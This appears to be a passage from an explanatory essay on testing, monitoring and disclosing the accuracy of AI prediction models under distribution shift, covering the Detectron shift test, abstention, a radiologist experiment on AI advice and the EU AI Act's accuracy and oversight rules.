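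Outcomes may also arrive late, which is a particular problem for small sites. A clinic with five suitable patients a week takes 40 weeks to collect 200 of them. If each outcome takes a year to learn, the clinic has its result after about 21 months, when the patients or the treatment may have changed again. Using past records avoids this wait for the first test but not for later ones.

A small site could settle for 50 cases and a margin of error of 10 points, which is enough to detect a drop from 85% to 60% but not one from 85% to 80%. It could also pool its cases with those of similar sites, but it would have to assume that the sites are similar. Even larger sites can't detect small changes between rounds of testing. If a hospital tests 200 new cases each time, the difference between two rounds has a margin of about 7 points.

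Once staff act on the predictions, accuracy becomes harder to measure. *From bedside to bench*, a paper on clinical prediction research, says that validation after deployment brings its own challenges. One is that a useful model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors treat 20 of those 50 in time to prevent it. Only 30 then deteriorate, so the model appears to have been right about 30% of the flagged patients instead of 50%. A hospital that retrained the model on these records would be training it to rate patients like those 20 as low risk.

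These are good reasons to test less often or less precisely, but none of them makes it safer to assume that a test done elsewhere applies. They are also a reason to keep external validation, which Youssef and colleagues want to replace. A hospital choosing among ten models can't run ten silent trials, and outside studies can help it decide which one to try. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the more moderate position, which seems right, that the amount of validation should depend on where people will use the model and what harm its errors could cause. A model for one institution needs local and then silent testing, while validation across institutions matters more for a model that others will adopt.

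### Monitoring for change

Between rounds of testing, software can compare recent inputs with the training data without needing the correct answers. The detectors in the previous section checked one case at a time, but comparing a batch of cases together can reveal a shift too slight to show in any one of them.

Ginsberg and colleagues developed a test of this kind, the *Detectron*, which looks for changes in the inputs that could harm a particular classifier. It works as follows:

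1. Take a batch of recent cases, say 50, without their correct answers.
2. Train a new model of the same kind on the original training data, with the additional goal of disagreeing with the deployed model on the batch. Each disagreement counts for only 1/51 as much as a correct answer on a training case, so even 50 disagreements are not worth one extra error on the training data.
3. Train up to four more models in the same way, each on the cases where none of the earlier ones managed to disagree. Record the share of the batch on which at least one new model disagrees.
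4. Do the same for 100 batches of held-out cases from the original population. If the share for the recent batch is higher than for 95% of these, raise an alarm.

A new model can hardly disagree with the deployed one on familiar cases without also getting training cases wrong, but it has more freedom to disagree on unfamiliar ones. Two models could agree on every photograph of a cat or dog in the training data and still give opposite answers for cartoons, because the data doesn't determine how to classify a cartoon. When a new model can easily disagree with the deployed one, it is a sign that the training data provides little evidence for the deployed model's answers.

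A second version of the test measures how uncertain the models' combined predictions are, instead of counting disagreements. The table gives the share of shifted batches that this version detected, with the best result among seven other methods in brackets. Every method had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| What changed | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, from the original test to the new one | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
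| Tissue slides, from one set of hospitals to another | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart patients' records, between health systems | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

The CIFAR-10 results are impressive because Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new images just like the old ones. The best model they tested fell from 98.4% accuracy on the old images to 95.5% on the new ones. Counting errors would take about 170 cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size at the same false-alarm rate, while the Detectron needed 50 cases and no answers. But the Detectron only detects that the inputs have changed in a way that could matter, not how much accuracy has fallen.

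Shifts would be harder to detect in real use than in these experiments. Every case in a shifted batch came from the new population, whereas a hospital might have 5 unfamiliar patients in a batch of 50. A 5% false-alarm rate is also too high for regular checks. A hospital that ran the test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To bring that down to 5%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per check, and 100 comparison batches are too few to set a threshold for that rate. More comparison batches would solve this, but each one requires training up to five models, and the test would miss more real shifts at the stricter threshold.

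Like the detectors for single cases, the Detectron can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so somebody still has to check a few of the model's answers regularly, even when the Detectron raises no alarm. When it does raise one, it makes sense to test the model locally again, since many shifts do no harm.

Switching the model off at every alarm could also cause harm. Ginsberg and colleagues imagine a detector that approves a model from hospital A for hospitals B and C but not for D. Patients at D might then get worse care. When they applied the Detectron to a model trained on pictures of light-skinned celebrities, it quickly raised an alarm about pictures of people with darker skin. Ginsberg and colleagues say such alarms don't excuse developers from collecting more diverse data.

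### Sending cases to people

A model can also *abstain*, giving no answer for some cases and leaving them to a person. In the running example, a model that abstained on every out-of-distribution case would bring the total to 82 right out of 100, the same as for a user who heeds a perfect warning. Unlike a model that only warns, an abstaining model shows no answer that could sway the user.

Ginsberg and colleagues adapted their test from a 2020 theory of abstention called *PQ learning*. The theory looks for a classifier that, with high probability, satisfies

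share of familiar cases it declines + share of unfamiliar cases it answers wrongly ≤ ε

for a small number ε, whatever the unfamiliar cases look like. This is a strong promise, but the original method assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the labels contain no errors, and that the correct answers follow the same rule for both kinds of case. It also says nothing about how many cases people will have to handle. A classifier that declined every unfamiliar case could keep the promise, and a hospital full of unfamiliar patients would get no help from it.

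The usual way to decide when a model should abstain is to use its own uncertainty estimates, but these become less reliable as inputs shift away from the training data, which is when they matter most. Ginsberg and colleagues cite a large 2019 comparison in which every method's estimates got steadily worse as the shift increased. Disagreement between models may be a better guide. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the deployed model was more accurate on images where all the new models agreed with it, in both the old and the new image sets.

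Agarwal and colleagues tested whether showing people a model's answer helps when they can consider it along with everything else they know. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a neural network trained on about 250,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each possible finding. The researchers judged everyone against the combined opinion of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

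The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions perfectly with a radiologist's assessment would have raised this to 0.88. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' assessments on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since their estimates moved 18% closer to its predictions. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists arrived at their final estimate:

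log-odds of disease = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's output (b) and their own judgment (d). In the version that best fit the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's output is nine times as likely for a patient who has the disease as for one who doesn't. If the two judgments are independent, the correct estimate is 69%. With the fitted weights, the radiologist would estimate 34%.

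Giving the AI too little weight makes its help less useful, but can't by itself make anyone worse off. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This second mistake could make them worse off, because they could count the same evidence twice. The AI's help improved their assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but worsened them when it was uncertain.

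These radiologists often failed to follow a model that was better than they were. The four-premise argument, like most worries about distribution shift, is about people who follow a model when it is wrong. A general warning from their employer about a suspected shift might have led the radiologists to give the AI even less weight on the cases where it was right.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, but in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help, though many more would if training could teach radiologists to combine its prediction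 with their own evidence correctly.

This policy relies on the AI's own confidence, which can be misleading after a shift in the cases it handles. An organisation that adopts the policy therefore needs local tests and monitoring even more than one that uses the model as an adviser.

US regulators have generally preferred the adviser role. The AI tools for clinical decisions approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically support a clinician rather than act alone, according to Agarwal and colleagues, who cite a 2020 article. This arrangement depends heavily on premises 3 and 4, since the clinician has to notice and correct the tool's errors. The relevant measure of real-world performance is then how well clinicians do with the tool. In the radiology experiment, clinicians did no better with it, on average, than without it.

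### What users are told

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of *high-risk* systems to state their systems' accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use (Article 15). High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system and which users can expect, as well as any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the aim is for *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, to understand its outputs and use them appropriately.

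Under Article 14, the people who supervise a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output, according to the text of the Act in ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The three articles follow the four-premise argument quite closely. The provider states a score and the conditions under which it may not hold, and a person is then supposed to notice and correct the errors, but that person can be aware of over-reliance without knowing which outputs are wrong.

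None of these three articles applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to write standards on how to comply.

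Those standards will matter a good deal because the articles leave a lot unspecified. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, says that high-risk systems and their uses vary so much that useful general criteria for accuracy are inherently hard to derive. The duty to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy is also limited to those that are known or foreseeable, and a provider that has tested its system at only one site may know of few.

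An experiment on disclosure gives some idea of what such rules could achieve. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people complete thirty tasks, in which they decided whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and then learned whether the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. All the good systems had a stated accuracy of about 90%, but so did a third of the bad ones. That third represented models that do well on a test and fail in use.

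Some participants saw each system's stated accuracy, and others saw nothing about the systems. Three, six or nine out of ten systems were bad, depending on the group. The first two columns of figures below follow from these settings, and the last shows how many more correct answers people gave when they saw the stated accuracies.

| Bad systems, of 10 | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of one picked from those with a stated 90% | Extra correct answers in ten tasks |
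|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

So the same stated accuracy of 90% could mean 81% or 34% in use, depending on how many of the systems with good scores were bad. People used the figures sensibly to avoid systems with low scores, but they did not get better at deciding whether to use an AI at all. When nine of the ten systems were bad, participants in these groups still handed over about a third of their decisions, although the researchers had expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, well above the 34% in the table.

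Another group of 30 people, who also faced nine bad systems and one good one, saw each system's stated accuracy and a rating of the data behind it, which together were enough to identify the good system. This group gave about three more correct answers in ten tasks than people who saw neither, but they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to an AI. They got about five fewer answers right in thirty than they would have by always using the good system. Like the radiologists, they relied too little on an AI that was better than they were, even though they had full information about it.

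Erlei and colleagues suggest that light, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex, detailed reporting. Their results only partly support this. The stated accuracy alone helped when three or six of the ten systems were bad. When nine were bad, it brought no detectable benefit, while the additional rating brought a large one. The rating was also always right about whether a system would work in practice, which no provider can promise for a site it hasn't tested. A system that is right on only 15% of yes-or-no questions is also an extreme failure, since anyone who recognised it could reverse its answers.

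Providers can give deployers the information they need to judge whether a score applies. The provider of a hypothetical skin model might write, "The model was right on 90% of 500 adults at two hospitals in 2025 and on 74% of 200 patients at a third. It was not tested on children." A clinic that treats many children would learn from this that it has to run its own test before using the model, which it could not have learned from "90% accurate".
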